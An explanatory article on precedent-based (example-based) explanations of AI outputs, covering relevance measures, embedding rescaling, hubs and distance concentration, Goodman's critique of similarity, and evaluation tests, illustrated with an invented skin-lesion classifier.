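# Explaining AI outputs by similar past cases, and the reference class problem

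## What it means to explain an output by past cases

A precedent-based explanation accounts for an AI system's output by showing past cases similar to the input. It is also called a case-based or example-based explanation. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) gives the example of a program that estimates house prices and supports its estimate for one house by listing similar houses and their sale prices. The more common approach, feature attribution, instead divides the credit for an output among the features of the input, such as the house's floor area and location.

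Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, call an explanation "precedent-based" if it supports a judgement by pointing to related cases. In their first example, a woman in a bar tells her friend that he is over the limit and should not drive home. To persuade him, she mentions that a court has just convicted someone who was in much the same state.

The wording of explanations by past cases varies a good deal. *Position* (Dodge, 2022), which argues against the whole practice, gives two samples from earlier experiments. In one, a defendant named Iliana has ten exact matches in the training data, six of whom reoffended. In the other, an insurance customer reads about Claire, a previous customer aged 38 with 18 years of driving experience, who had one accident in the following year. A reader can draw different conclusions from the first sample, which counts outcomes in a group, than from the second,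 which describes one person.

### The five working parts

For example, a hospital might use a neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as "benign" or "malignant". For one patient, the screen shows the output "benign" along with the ten stored lesions nearest to hers, of which nine are benign and one is malignant. Five things had to be in place before the screen could show this, and someone made a choice about each.

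The first is the **case store**, the collection of past cases that the explanation draws on. Usually it is the labelled data the developers used to train the model. In this example, it might be 20,000 photographs, each with a diagnosis. Some diagnoses may rest on a biopsy and others on a quick look. A search for the ten nearest lesions always returns ten, so a patient with a rare melanoma that is missing from the store still gets ten "similar" cases, however different they are from the patient's.

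The system compares photographs by their **embeddings**, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its inputs internally. Comparing them pixel by pixel would not be useful, because shifting the camera slightly changes every pixel. A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers, and the numbers at any one layer can serve as the embedding, which may contain hundreds of entries. Each embedding marks a point in a space, and nearby points count as similar. *Understanding Similarity* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) describes how psychologists had long before modelled human judgements in this way, with items as points and the distance between two points standing for how dissimilar people find the items.

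"Nearby" still needs a definition, and the **relevance measure** supplies it. This is the function that scores how relevant a stored case is to the input. Two common choices are Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value reaches its maximum of 1 when the two embeddings point the same way. Suppose that embeddings had only two entries, with the patient's lesion at (3, 4), stored lesion A at (6, 8) and stored lesion B at (4, 3). The cosine similarity between the patient's lesion and A is 50/50 = 1, and for B it is 24/25 = 0.96, so A ranks first. But B ranks first by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, because it is only about 1.4 from the patient's lesion, while A is 5 away.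 If A is malignant and B benign, the diagnosis at the top of the doctor's screen depends on which formula is used.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) give a general definition in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*. Given an input, the model's output for it and a relevance measure R, the explanation is the training case with the highest R. They also include a very different kind of measure, based on how training adjusts the model, but the definition keeps the same form.

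Showing the single top case is one possible **selection rule**. The lesion screen uses another, showing the ten stored cases closest to the input (the k nearest neighbours, with k = 10). Dodge lists three ways to draw the neighbourhood: fix a radius and report everything inside it, widen the circle until it holds k cases of any label, or widen it until it holds k cases of one particular label. The third can mislead, because a rule that collects the ten nearest *benign* lesions will show ten benign lesions out of ten for every patient, including those with melanoma. The proportion on the screen is then an artefact of the rule. Cummins and Bridge prefer a rule that picks a case of the same class lying between the input and the decision boundary, the line where the output would change. For example, if the output is that you are over the alcohol limit, the rule might pick someone who drank less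 than you and was also over it, which makes it very probable that you are over it too.

The last step is the **inference** from the cases to the output. A doctor could read the ten lesions as evidence about the network (it gave this output because of lesions like these) or about the patient (lesions like hers are mostly benign, so hers probably is). The second reading turns a frequency in a group into a probability for one person, but she belongs to many groups with different frequencies, which philosophers call the reference class problem. "Nine out of ten" also has to be compared with the share of benign lesions in the whole store. If that share is 95%, ten lesions drawn at random would include 9.5 benign ones on average, so the resemblance gives no reason to think this lesion is safer than any other. And a one-in-ten chance of melanoma, taken at face value, is far too high to send the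 patient home, even though "benign" is the better bet.

### From case-based reasoning to neural networks

The practice of explaining outputs by past cases grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Case-based reasoning developed from Roger Schank's work on memory and the role of reminding in human problem solving. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, identify the first such system as Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, built in Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Their standard example is a physician whose patient reminds him of another he treated two weeks earlier. If the important symptoms prompted the reminder, rather than something like hair colour, he can reuse the earlier diagnosis and treatment.

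Aamodt and Plaza describe the method as a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal after testing it, for instance in the real world or with a teacher.
4. Retain whatever will help with future problems.

In medicine, the melanoma platform in *DERMA* follows the same four steps and justifies its diagnoses by analogy with earlier ones.

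Dodge points out that a precedent-based explanation covers only retrieval and reuse. This matters because in the full cycle somebody also tests the borrowed answer before the system stores it as experience. On the lesion screen, nobody has tested the answer "benign", and the ten cases appear next to it whether or not a biopsy would confirm it.

In 1999 Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed using past cases to explain a system that does no case-based reasoning. Keane and Kenny recount that the system was a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. For a new patient, Caruana and colleagues took the activations of the network's hidden layer (the units between input and output), computed their Euclidean distance from the activations for every training patient, and offered the closest patients as the explanation. The lesion screen derives from this proposal. The 1999 paper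 gave no detailed results and reported no trials with users.

At about the same time, a group in South Korea developed a similar pairing using a different method. They set one input feature at a time to zero, measured how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training data. They then used these averages to weight the original features when searching for similar cases. Keane and Kenny consider this the more complete body of work, though later reviews mostly credit Caruana. Keane and Kenny's survey started from 1,102 search results and found only 21 distinct systems in which a case retriever explains a separate neural network.

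Caruana's network computed each prediction from the new patient's data and the weights fixed in training. The stored patients were not used in that computation, and similar ones were retrieved only afterwards.

### Faithful, supported, useful

The ten lesions can be judged as an explanation in three separate ways. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. Evidential support is how much reason the cases give to believe the output is correct. Usefulness is whether the cases help the person reading them accept the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

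Earlier writers draw parts of this distinction. Cummins and Bridge borrow from Sørmo and colleagues a contrast between transparency, which is about how a system found its answer, and justification, which they define as supporting the answer and convincing the user that it is correct. That definition combines two different things, because whether an argument convinces someone doesn't depend only on how strong it is. Hanawa and colleagues contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader. A plausible explanation can still be harmful, as when ten similar lesions persuade a doctor of a wrong diagnosis.

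Small changes to the invented example show how the three differ. Suppose first that the hospital's system does count the labels of the ten nearest lesions, but that the nine "benign" labels came from a hurried glance and several of those lesions later turned out to be melanomas. The explanation is faithful to how the system works, but the labels it cites are bad evidence that the new lesion is benign.

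Now suppose the network has learned a shortcut. Doctors measure the lesions that worry them, so most training photographs with a ruler in the frame showed malignant lesions, and the network labels this lesion "benign" because its photograph has no ruler. A separate program retrieves ten biopsied lesions of matching size, colour and border, nine of them benign. These cases are decent evidence about the patient, but they played no part in the network's output. A doctor who thinks they explain the output will also trust the network when it labels a melanoma "benign" because there is no ruler in the photograph.

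An explanation can also be faithful and well supported but unhelpful. The doctor may already know that most lesions of this type are harmless. She needs to know what distinguishes the one malignant neighbour from the other nine, and a row of ten thumbnails may not show it. Experiments are needed to determine how readers respond to such displays.

An explanation by past cases is not necessarily faithful just because a count of the neighbours' labels gives the same answer as the network. In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a neural network with an explicit case-based model on a task of bidding in an electricity market. The case-based model scores each action by adding up what it earned in past cases, weighted by how relevant each case is. The two models chose the same action for 95.9% of inputs, but for the aggressive bidding strategy, one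 of three, the correlation between the network's scores and the support from past cases was only 0.112.

Yan and colleagues also fitted a linear model to the network's embeddings, which let them write each fitted score as a weighted sum over training cases. Each of the 250 bidding inputs they examined had some negative weights. A past case with a negative weight counts against an action that worked well in that case, so it isn't a precedent in the usual sense. The sum still gives the correct fitted score, but its weights do not measure how relevant the cases are.

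### When the explanation is the computation

The worry about faithfulness mostly disappears for a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which learns no weights. To classify a new lesion, it measures the distance to every stored lesion and outputs the majority label among the ten closest. The ten lesions on the screen are the ones it counted, so a reader can redo the count by hand. Changing five of the nine benign labels to "malignant" would flip the output, whereas the same change in the store behind an already trained neural network would leave that network's output unchanged.

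This is why Dodge calls nearest neighbours one of the few settings in which the practice is sound, and conjectures that using it with other kinds of model is a bad idea. With those models, the cases can contradict the output they are meant to explain, as when the output is A but only a tenth of the nearby cases are A. In an earlier study that Dodge co-authored, 16% of the test data had this sort of flaw, with fewer than half of the identical individuals sharing the label. The objection is strong when the cases are presented as the model's reasons, but weaker when they are openly offered as separate evidence, and a mismatch between neighbours and output is then a useful warning.

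Even a nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its advantage only if the explanation shows the cases that were counted. Cummins and Bridge classify by the nearest neighbours and then explain with a different case, closer to the boundary. They concede that this loses some fidelity, though they do not think the loss is large. It could be large when the count is close. In an example adapted from theirs, two neighbours with similarity 0.4 each were over the drink-drive limit, and one with similarity 0.75 was under it. Weighted by similarity, "over" wins by 0.8 to 0.75, and showing a single well-chosen over-the-limit case would hide how narrow that was. Even cases that fully determine the output may be too complex for a person to interpret directly if they have very many features, as *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes.

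Some neural networks nearly have the same property. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes networks that learn an embedding and then predict by weighting the labels of the training cases according to their distance from the input. The training cases do produce the output, but all of them contribute, so a screen showing ten cases would show only part of the sum.

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, explain each output with a short list of past cases. They trained an image network with 20 convolutional layers, froze it, and had a nearest-neighbour classifier make the predictions from the embeddings at one layer, using cosine similarity. On a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this classifier matched the original network's accuracy with embeddings from layer 16 or 19, but did much worse with layer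 15. The listed cases are the ones the new classifier counts to make its prediction. They may not explain the original network's outputs, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons and can even make different mistakes.

A reader can check the count but not why these ten images were the nearest, which depends on the embedding. Dong and colleagues compared embeddings from different layers, using the same photograph of a blue car, the same case store and the same relevance measure. The earliest layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures, many of them blue and white. The middle layers retrieved cars with a similar hood and headlights. The deepest layers retrieved a broader range of vehicles, some of which look quite unlike the car in the photograph.

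## What distance between embeddings measures

The blue car had different neighbours at different layers because each layer's embedding compares photographs in different respects. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a statement that two things are similar is incomplete until someone specifies in what respects, just as "to the left of" is incomplete until someone adds of what.

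Nelson Goodman gives the example of baggage at an airport check-in. A bystander may notice shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger about destination and owner. Which two bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

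Saying how two cases are similar removes the ambiguity. Goodman adds that it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary, because two lesions that are "similar in having an irregular border" both have an irregular border. The lesion screen would be better if it showed "nine of ten stored lesions with an irregular border were benign", which a doctor can check, instead of "nine of ten similar lesions were benign", which she can't do much with.

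The ten lesions may not even have a feature in common. Goodman imagines three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. In the same way, one stored lesion may resemble the patient's in colour, another in its border and a third in the hair across it.

### Why counting shared properties doesn't help

To judge how alike two things are, we have to choose the respects in which we compare them. Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling theorem" shows that we can't avoid this choice by counting all the properties they share. Blumson sets out the proof, a counting argument, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*

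Suppose lesions differ only in being dark or pale and in having a regular or irregular border. That gives four complete descriptions. Each property corresponds to a set of these descriptions, and every set counts as a property. "Dark" corresponds to the two dark descriptions, and "dark or irregular" to three of the four. There are 2⁴ = 16 such sets, including the empty one. A lesion has a property if the set contains its description, so each lesion has 8 properties. Any two lesions with different descriptions share exactly 4.

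If every combination of features counts as a property, any two different things share the same number of properties. A dark, irregular lesion and a dark, regular one share the property of being dark. A dark, irregular lesion and a pale, regular one share the property of being "either dark and irregular or pale and regular", which the dark, regular lesion lacks. With n possible complete descriptions, any two things with different descriptions share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, and each has another 2ⁿ⁻² that the other lacks. They therefore always share one third of the properties that at least one of them has, so by this measure a duckling and a swan are as similar as two different swans.

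Nobody believes this, so we have to reject one of the assumptions. Blumson argues that the assumption that contrived properties count is harder to drop than it looks. He says that the philosopher David Armstrong's influential account of which properties really exist implies that each thing has at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. Goodman thought such weights were too unstable to be useful in philosophy, because importance changes with context and interest. That is less of a problem for a hospital, where the context can stay fixed because the purpose is to tell melanomas from harmless lesions. But somebody still has to choose weights that suit this purpose.

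The weights matter for prediction too. Suppose a scientist has plotted several measurements that lie on a straight line. Goodman observes that a new point would be like the old ones whether or not it fell on the line, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier points. His best-known version of the puzzle uses the invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue emeralds and the ugly duckling as cases of a single theorem. So the resemblance of past cases to a new one is a reason to expect the same outcome only if they resemble it in respects relevant to that outcome.

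### Rescaling an embedding

Distance between embeddings implicitly gives some entries more weight than others. Straight-line distance adds up the squared differences between the entries of two embeddings, so an entry that varies widely counts for more than one that hardly varies. How much each entry varies is a by-product of training the model to predict accurately, and two models can predict equally well but place the same cases at very different distances.

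*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) demonstrates this for a simple kind of recommender system. The model gives each user and item an embedding, and predicts how well an item suits a user from the dot product of their embeddings (the a · b in the formula for cosine similarity). Suppose the items are three films, A, B and C, and the user's embedding is (2, 1). Multiplying the first entry of every film's embedding by 3 and dividing the first entry of the user's embedding by 3 changes the user's embedding to (2/3, 1).

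| | Embedding before | Embedding after | Predicted score, before and after | Cosine with A before | Cosine with A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 | | |
| Film B | (1, −1) | (3, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Film C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

The factor of 3 cancels in each dot product, so every prediction stays the same, but the film most similar to A changes from C to B. The nearest neighbour also changes under straight-line distance, because C's distance from A grows from 1 to 3 while B's stays at 2.

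In general, let X be the table of which users chose which items. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user embeddings and the rows of B are the item embeddings. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal,

(AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ

so multiplying A by D and B by D⁻¹ changes the embeddings and leaves the predictions alone. Whether training has any preference among these versions depends on the penalty that developers add to keep the numbers small. If they penalise the product ABᵀ, every D gives the same total, so neither the data nor the training objective favours one version over another. If they penalise the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately, one scaling comes out best and the cosines are unique. The choice of penalty has nothing to do with similarity, though. Steck and colleagues note that penalising the product tends to predict better on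 new data, and they leave open whether the unique cosines from the separate penalties match what people mean by similar.

When the embeddings have as many entries as there are items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, so each item resembles only itself, yet the system still makes the same predictions. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items that fell into five known groups, with 50 entries per embedding. Three fairly ordinary scalings of one trained model gave very different results for which items belonged together. They judged this by looking at plots, since they knew of no good measure of similarity in meaning.

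Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one. The argument applies directly to the last layer of a network like the lesion classifier, which multiplies each entry of the final embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Tripling one entry for all photographs and dividing its weights by three leaves every diagnosis the same, but can change which ten lesions are nearest. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours some scalings over others, but only because they keep the weights small. Two networks could therefore give every possible patient the same diagnosis and still retrieve different lesions for the same patient. This counts heavily against presenting the lesions as the reason for the diagnosis, because the choice of lesions depends partly on a scaling that doesn't affect any diagnosis.

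### Training on embeddings of length 1

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but blames the training rather than the cosine. His remedy is to hold every embedding at length 1 throughout training. Tripling one entry would change the lengths, so the rescaled version is no longer a permitted solution. For embeddings of length 1, moreover,

‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

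and the two formulas always rank the neighbours in the same order. A doctor would then never see one lesion at the top under cosine similarity and another under straight-line distance.

Dividing each embedding by its length after training doesn't work, because cosine similarity already does this and film C's similarity still fell from 0.71 to 0.32.

Bouhsine's proof needs a further condition, that the stored items are varied enough that no rescaling of the entries can keep every length at 1 while changing the cosines. For example, a store might hold only two items, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first entries by 1.22 and their second entries by 0.71 gives roughly (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but have a cosine of 0.5. Adding the item (0, 1) rules out this rescaling, because its length stays at 1 only if the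 second entries keep their scale, and then the first entries must keep theirs too. A real store with thousands of varied items will normally meet the condition, so the remedy should work in practice.

Several widely used methods already train this way, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Steck and colleagues had also suggested training on cosine similarity, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. However, a hospital's network trained in the usual way to output "benign" or "malignant" has no such constraint, and the hospital would have to retrain it to benefit.

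Even when the cosine is unique, it may not measure a relevant similarity, so Goodman's question about which respects count is still open. By Bouhsine's own principle, a distance is meaningful only if it fits the training objective. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, so two pictures end up close together roughly when similar captions would suit them. If the captions said "a mole on an arm" and never mentioned the mole's border, that similarity would be well defined but of little use for diagnosis.

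### Easy features take up most of the distance

Training tends to give the most weight to features that are easy to learn. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to output two features of strings of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was whether a particular digit was 1. The hard one was whether the number of ones among four other digits was odd, which can't be determined from any single digit because changing any of the four flips the answer. By the end of training, the network output both features perfectly on strings that were not in its training data.

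In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the embedding just before the output, while the hard feature explains around 5%. In other words, you can predict about half of the variation in the embedding from the easy feature's value, but very little from the hard one's.

A rough calculation shows the effect on neighbours. Suppose the squared distance between two random strings averages 100, the easy and hard features account for exactly 50% and 5% of it, and the other 45% is unrelated to either feature. The average squared distance is then 45 between strings that agree on both features, 55 between strings that differ only on the hard feature, and 145 between strings that differ only on the easy one. A search for neighbours will therefore sort the strings strongly by the easy feature and only weakly by the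 hard one, even though the network uses both without error. If a diagnosis depended on a hard feature, the search could select the ten nearest lesions largely without regard to it.

Part of the reason is that the network learns easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The other part is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To find out whether exactly one of two digits is 1, for example, it can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods leave different patterns in the embedding, so the intermediate results may take up more of the embedding than the answer does. The gap disappeared only when the researchers both trained the hard feature first and counted all the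 patterns among the relevant digits.

Features present in 10% of the training strings also explained less of the variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a feature that seldom varies can't account for much variation. But Lampinen and colleagues also point out that a network gets fewer chances to learn from a rare feature and so learns it later. This is a concern for any diagnosis that depends on a rare sign.

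It is hard to predict which feature a network will weight most. In tests with pictures of single objects, plain convolutional networks gave most weight to colour. ResNets, which add shortcut connections between layers, gave most weight to shape, although both types learned shape most slowly. With three objects in each picture, both types favoured colour and texture over shape. These were small networks trained on artificial data, with a separate output for each feature. A network that outputs a single diagnosis might weight features differently. Lampinen and colleagues cite similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

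They also compared separately trained networks by checking which inputs each one places close together. Networks trained on the same hard tasks matched each other less well than they matched networks trained only on easier tasks. A hospital that retrained its lesion classifier could therefore get the same diagnoses with different neighbours, even without any rescaling.

Text embeddings can be lopsided in a similar way. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, review studies of BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, in which a few "outlier dimensions" with very large values dominate the embeddings. They also warn against reading cosines as percentages, because the average cosine between random embeddings approaches 1 when the centre of the data lies far from the origin. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to the first entry of both gives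 (11, 0) and (10, 1), which have a cosine of 0.995 but are exactly as far apart as before. A displayed similarity of 0.99 therefore means little until someone compares it with the figure for two cases picked at random.

Evening out the dimensions to correct this could make the model worse at its main task. Across three language models and nine tasks, Rudman and Eickhoff mostly got better performance by making the variation less even. Developers who care about accuracy therefore have a reason to leave the imbalance alone.

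### Features missing from the input

A network can't give any weight to a feature it never receives, and Dodge argues that this can completely reorder the neighbours. Suppose the two things that matter about a lesion are its asymmetry and how fast it has grown over the past year. Stored case A differs from the patient's lesion by 2 units on each, case B by 3 in asymmetry and 1 in growth, and case C by 1 in asymmetry and 4 in growth. The straight-line distances are 2.8 for A, 3.2 for B and 4.1 for C. A single photograph shows asymmetry but not growth, so ranking by the photograph alone gives the order C, A, B, with the least similar case first.

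Leaving out growth doesn't make the explanation less faithful, since the network had no information about growth either. But it does weaken the cases as evidence about the patient, and a better distance formula can't fix that. Dodge contrasts chess, where the board contains everything that matters, with car insurance, where the company may know a customer's mileage but not her drinking habits or appetite for risk. He concedes that missing features probably harm every style of explanation, but suspects they harm this one most because it relies on distance.

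He also points out that the same distance can mean different things in different parts of the embedding space. A stored case one unit away from the patient's lesion will have received the same output if the lesion is far from the decision boundary, but may well have received the opposite output if the lesion is close to it. A rule such as "show only cases with a similarity above 0.9" is therefore much more reassuring for patients whose lesions are far from the boundary.

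### Distances bunch together

Embeddings often have hundreds of entries, and distances in spaces with that many dimensions become almost equal, an effect known as distance concentration. It arises because a squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent, the total grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of d. The differences between squared distances therefore shrink relative to their size as d increases.

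If every entry of an embedding is a random number between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two points in d dimensions averages d/6, with a standard deviation of √(7d/180). In 3 dimensions that is 0.5 ± 0.34, so some pairs are many times further apart than others. In 100 dimensions it is 16.7 ± 2.0, and in 10,000 dimensions it is 1,667 ± 20, a spread of about 1%. The tenth-nearest case is then hardly any closer than the fiftieth, and a slight change to the photograph could swap them. Users who see only the ten nearest cases can't tell how close the others were.

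Real data are less extreme because their entries are not independent. How extreme they are depends on their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) lists estimates for 50 real data sets. One, a collection of spoken letters, has 617 measurements per recording but an estimated intrinsic dimension of only about 14. An embedding with hundreds of entries may likewise behave as though it had far fewer.

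### Hubs

Radovanović and colleagues studied a related effect, in which some stored items, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. They measured this by counting how often each point appeared in the other points' lists of k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, because every point lists k neighbours, but the counts can be very uneven.

In one experiment, 10,000 points were scattered uniformly at random, and each point's count was the number of other points that had it among their 5 nearest neighbours. The skewness of these counts is 0 if their distribution is symmetrical and large if a few points have very high counts. With straight-line distance, it was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. For points drawn from a normal distribution, it reached 19.2 in 100 dimensions. Most of the 50 real data sets were also skewed in this direction,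 and those with more dimensions tended to be more skewed, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The data set of spoken letters had a skewness of 1.1, which is more in line with its intrinsic dimension of 14 than with the 617 measurements of each letter.

Criteo AI Lab's *On Nearest Neighbors and Hubs in High-Dimensional Data* attributes hubs to high dimension combined with some centrality in the data. A point near the centre is, on average, closer to everything else than a point near the edge is. In three dimensions this matters little, because an input at the edge usually has stored cases right beside it that are closer than any central case. In 100 dimensions hardly any input has such close neighbours. All the stored cases are far away at nearly the same distance, so the small advantage of being central is often enough to put a case in the top ten. This account fits the exception that Radovanović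 and colleagues found, in which cosine similarity produced no marked hubs on normally distributed data, which spread equally in all directions and so have no central direction.

Holding embeddings at length 1 during training does not prevent hubs. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, looked at systems that find images from captions using encoders such as CLIP. They searched 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions, five written for each photograph. If every search had succeeded, each photograph would have come first 5 times. The most common hub came first 102 times, so at least 97 of those captions described some other picture. (An attacker can also make hubs on purpose, and these are far stronger.)

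On the lesion screen, a benign hub would add a "benign" to the count for many patients, whatever their lesions looked like. Stored cases appear a fixed number of times on average, so a few very popular cases leave fewer places for the rest. Radovanović and colleagues describe "antihubs" that appear in few lists or none. If one of the store's few examples of a rare melanoma were an antihub, doctors might never see it. The hospital can easily detect both problems by counting how often each stored case appears.

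Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not occur when the neighbours are all the cases within a fixed distance instead of the nearest ten. Under this rule, which is Dodge's fixed-radius rule, a patient whose lesion resembles nothing in the store also gets no matches instead of ten poor ones. But the more tightly the distances bunch together, the harder it is to choose the radius, because a slight increase can take it from including no cases to including most of the store.

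## Choosing past cases that reflect the model

The lesion classifier does not compare the patient's photograph with stored ones, so a separate program picks the ten cases after the network produces its output. The program computes a relevance score for every stored case and shows the ten highest-scoring ones. How well those cases reflect the network depends on what the score is based on.

### Inputs, layers and gradients

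Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that stands for an input x. The two usual measures are then

R_distance(x, x′) = −‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²

R_cosine(x, x′) = cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

The minus sign makes the closest case score highest. Hanawa and colleagues tried three choices of φ. Setting φ(x) = x compares the raw inputs, such as the pixels of two photographs, and doesn't involve the network. Setting φ(x) = h_last uses the embedding from the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its output. Setting φ(x) = [h₁, h₂, …, h_last] joins the embeddings from all the hidden layers into one list.

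Another kind of score comes from the way networks learn. The loss for a case is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the case's label, so it is small when the network is confidently right. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight in the network: how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training on a case moves the weights against its gradient. The gradient cosine,

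R_gradient(z, z′) = cos(∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)),

is therefore close to 1 when training on either case would change the network in nearly the same way. Here z is the patient's photograph paired with the network's own output, since nobody knows the true label yet, and z′ is a stored photograph paired with its recorded label. (Influence functions use the same gradients to estimate how removing a stored case from training would change the output.)

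### Three minimum requirements

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests that any relevance measure should pass. They ran the tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using logistic regression and neural networks that were small even by the standards of the time. They repeated each test 10 times with 500 inputs.

The model randomisation test compares a trained network with an untrained one with random weights. For the same input, the measure ranks all the stored cases once with each network. The two networks compute their outputs in completely different ways, so if the measure reflects the network, the two rankings should be nearly uncorrelated.

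The identical class test checks whether the top case has the same label as the output. A picture of a dog would fail if the output were "cat." For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the classes of each data set into two, A and B, and trained a model to tell A from B. If cats and frogs both ended up in A, the top case for a cat has to be another cat to pass.

| Relevance measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
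|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Distance, last layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Distance, all layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine, all layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The figures are success rates averaged over the data sets and models. The raw-input measures were bound to fail the randomisation test because their formulas don't include the network, so the trained and random networks always give identical rankings. The all-layer measures failed because the two rankings had a correlation of nearly 0.8 on pictures of handwritten digits, probably because even layers with random weights tend to keep similar inputs close together. The last-layer measures passed overall, but their correlation was about 0.6 on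 one of the tabular data sets, so a hospital should run the test on its own network and data before relying on last-layer retrieval.

Passing the test doesn't show much. A program could shuffle the stored cases using a random number generator seeded with the network's weights. Any change to the weights would produce an unrelated order, so the program would pass, but a doctor could learn nothing from its cases about how the network works.

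The other two tests measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Hanawa and colleagues justify them with evidence that people tend to ignore an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake, and the dog looks like a mistake. But a measure can also fail these tests because it accurately reflects the model. If the patient's lesion is near the decision boundary, its nearest neighbour in the last layer may well be a melanoma, and the doctor ought to see it. Similarly, a network trained only to tell A from B doesn't need to keep cats and frogs apart in its last layer. That may be why straight-line distance on raw pixels and words did slightly better on the subclass test (0.644) than the same distance in the last layer (0.631).

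### Why gradient cosine agrees with the output

Hanawa and colleagues recommended gradient cosine, the only measure that did well on all three tests. Its almost perfect score on the class test comes largely from the labels that go into the formula. For logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, the measure splits into two factors:

R_gradient(z, z′) = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

The residual r is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the label and 0 for everything else. Suppose the model gives the patient's lesion a 90% probability of being benign, and so outputs "benign". The lesion's residual is (0.9 − 1, 0.1 − 0) = (−0.1, 0.1). A stored benign lesion with an 80% predicted probability of being benign has the residual (−0.2, 0.2), and the cosine between the two residuals is 1. A stored malignant lesion with a 30% predicted probability of being benign has the residual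 (0.3, −0.3), and its cosine with the patient's residual is −1.

With two classes, cos(r, r′) is 1 if the stored label matches the output and −1 if it doesn't. Pixel values are never negative, so cos(x, x′) can't be negative. When the output is "benign", no malignant lesion can therefore outrank a benign one, and if the store has plenty of benign lesions, all ten retrieved cases will be benign. The doctor would see the same unanimous result if the program searched only for the ten nearest benign lesions.

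Deep networks don't split up so neatly, but Hanawa and colleagues found that the residuals matter there too. In one of their tests, on small colour photographs in ten classes, a logistic regression model was right only 35% of the time, but for almost every input the ten cases with the highest gradient cosine all had the predicted label. Anyone who took this agreement as a sign that the output was correct would have been wrong about two times in three.

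A small convolutional network classified the same photographs with 72% accuracy. The labels of the top ten cases all matched its output for 92% of inputs when cases were ranked by gradient cosine, but for only 33% when they were ranked by last-layer cosine. Mixed labels are harder to present to a user, but they can indicate that an output is doubtful.

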